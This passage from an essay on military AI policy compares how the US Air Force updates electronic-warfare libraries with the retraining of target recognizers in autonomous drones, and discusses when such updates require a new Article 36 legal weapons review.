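Signing the list, threshold and recognizer as one package, and adding a physical rule and a fixed test, would cover most of the cases in the table without the military disadvantage of freezing the recognizer. These measures would still not protect a civilian vehicle that fits the physical rule and that nobody thought to photograph.

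### How the US Air Force updates its radar libraries

Air forces have decades of experience with recognition data that go out of date. Warning receivers and jammers on aircraft compare incoming signals with a library, much as anti-radiation weapons do, and the library becomes outdated when enemies change their radars. The Department of the Air Force's public manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) describes how American units update these libraries. It deals with electronic equipment on aircraft, so it applies to weapons only by analogy.

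If an enemy radar begins to use a pulse interval that is not in the library, the reprogramming center, which maintains the library, can ask intelligence analysts to confirm that the interval is a real mode of that radar. The center can start work before they answer. Its engineers test the change to the library in a laboratory, and in flight if necessary, then send the units a message that explains the effects of installing the change and of leaving it out. The major command, the headquarters responsible for those aircraft, decides whether to authorize installation.

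The manual calls this message "authorization, not direction, to load software", so commanders usually still have to decide whether to load it. Luke Air Force Base's own instruction (2024) forbids reprogramming any of its fighter wing's electronic warfare systems without the operations group commander's approval. Units that install a change must report it within 72 hours.

The manual sets three levels of urgency for changes. Routine changes wait for the next scheduled update. For urgent changes, the goal is to reach flying units within 72 hours after the need is validated. In an emergency, the center works around the clock and aims to release the change within 24 hours. It may also send out emergency data before checking that they work with the equipment that loads them onto aircraft, but this exception doesn't cover the laboratory test of the data.

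In practice, updates have often taken much longer. Colonel Joshua Koslov, then commander of the wing responsible for reprogramming, told reporters that the wing had updated F-15s and B-52s every three months, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Specialists involved in reprogramming told Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) that even an emergency data update for one known threat could take weeks or months, according to *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study based on research from 2021.

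Koslov set a goal of three hours. In June 2024, after an internal exercise, he said more than half of the wing's 70-odd systems were near or under that time (*How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). This is a commander's account of his own unit's exercise, and he acknowledged to Breaking Defense that the speed "will always depend on the system". His successor kept the three-hour goal (DefenseScoop, 2024).

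Updating faster means accepting some changes with less review. *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* (Aronson, 2023) describes a trial in which squadrons used a risk matrix to tell commanders how risky a hurried update was. Vedula and colleagues recommend that aircraft eventually use machine learning to reprogram themselves in flight, within seconds or minutes. That would leave no time for an analyst to validate a new entry or for a commander to refuse it.

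Some of these controls would suit recognizers. Intelligence analysts could confirm that plated trucks belong to the enemy before labelers call them armored vehicles, and units could record which version of the recognizer each drone carries. The Air Force also collects the signals of commercial systems, which it calls "white" data, so that its equipment can identify them correctly. A recognizer similarly needs pictures of tractors so that it can identify them correctly.

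The analogy is weaker here because a new library entry is easier to check than a retrained recognizer. The entry is a row of numbers, and adding it normally leaves the other rows unchanged. If it covers frequencies from 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz and pulse intervals from 0.9 to 1.1 milliseconds, a simple program can compare it with the white data and find that a ship's navigation radar at 3.05 gigahertz and 1.0 millisecond falls within both ranges. A retrained recognizer has no separate row for plated trucks, and training it to accept them can also change its scores for tractors.

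The Air Force's procedures depend on the same separation between mission data and operating software. Under the manual, a change to mission data alone is not a modification of the aircraft or system, while changes to the operating software go through a more demanding procedure. A neural network has no such separation, so an army that treated retraining as a data update would apply the less demanding procedure to a change in how the weapon selects its targets.

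### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but the treaty does not define "new". If government lawyers approve a tank-hunting drone in January and engineers retrain its recognizer eight times by July, it is unclear whether the approval still applies.

The ICRC holds that states must review an autonomous weapon again if its functioning changes in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets, and it gives machine learning as an example. Read literally, this covers any retraining that makes the recognizer classify one model of tractor as a target. If a new version were released every three weeks, a single recognizer could require about 17 reviews a year. The ICRC's general guidance on weapon reviews also covers any weapon that has passed a review "but that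 is subsequently modified".

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), the legal scholar Russell Buchan sets a higher bar for a new review. He argues that an existing weapon becomes new only through a material change, so states need not review AI weapons continuously. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not be material, but changing software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs would be. Retraining a recognizer falls between these examples, because the drone keeps the same task but may attack different objects. A lawyer who applied Buchan's test would still have to decide how many objects, such as tractors, the drone must treat differently before the change is material.

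Some governments use broader wording. Buchan quotes a British promise, in a 2016 document, to review a system again after "any change" in its use or capability, and an Australian guide under which reviews of autonomous weapons continue while they are in service. Sanders and Copeland argued in the ILA Reporter in 2020 that such reviews should be ongoing and might continue throughout a weapon's life. Better recognition of tanks under nets is arguably a change in capability, so the British wording could cover most retraining.

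More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States is not a party but conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy, in addition to the senior review under the Pentagon's autonomy directive.

Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, say the one headquarters office that writes the Army's legal opinions on weapons "cannot possibly keep pace" with innovation at the front. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, which they wrote in a personal capacity, describes a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tires on its tanks, friendly sensors stop recognizing them, and the army needs new software, perhaps within hours. Under Army policy, a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or expected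 effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and the office has to write a new one.

They suggest letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews, letting commanders in the theater of war approve some changes, and setting up a fast-track board at headquarters, with software to sort the cases. They also want the Army to define when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a review, but do not propose a definition.

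Moving the review closer to the front would make it faster but less expert. Buchan points out that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI weapon, or access to people who have it. A unit lawyer can confirm that the list still contains only tanks, but checking whether the recognizer now accepts tractors takes a large set of test pictures and someone who can interpret the results. Even good results may be hard to explain, and Buchan warns that a weapon's compliance may then be "more luck than judgement".

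Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja argue that a single legal review before purchase does not suit military AI, because suppliers keep changing it after delivery. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), they compare buying it to buying a service instead of a product, and they want states to build reviews into the development process. Software for cyberattacks is a precedent. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* notes that programmers often have to modify such tools for each operation, and that states may need to repeat their reviews as the software changes.

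McKee and Colclough mention an arrangement that could reconcile review with frequent releases, in which headquarters would review the basic weapon and lawyers in the theater would review modifications. For a recognizer, headquarters could approve the list, the labeling rules, the threshold, the test collection and a maximum error rate for each type of vehicle. Engineers could then issue versions that stay within these limits, with a quick check by the theater's lawyers. Any change to the limits would go back to headquarters. The ICRC's wording might still require a full review if a version within the limits selected different objects. But a government that tried to review every release fully would probably approve most of them without reading them.

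Rules for reviewing updates also have to prevent many small changes from adding up. Suppose they require a new review only if an update raises the error rate for some type of vehicle by more than half a percentage point. Sixteen updates that each add 0.4 points would raise the error rate for harvesters from 1 to 7.4 percent within a year without triggering a review. To avoid this, testers have to compare each release with the version the lawyers approved in January, rather than with the one it replaces.
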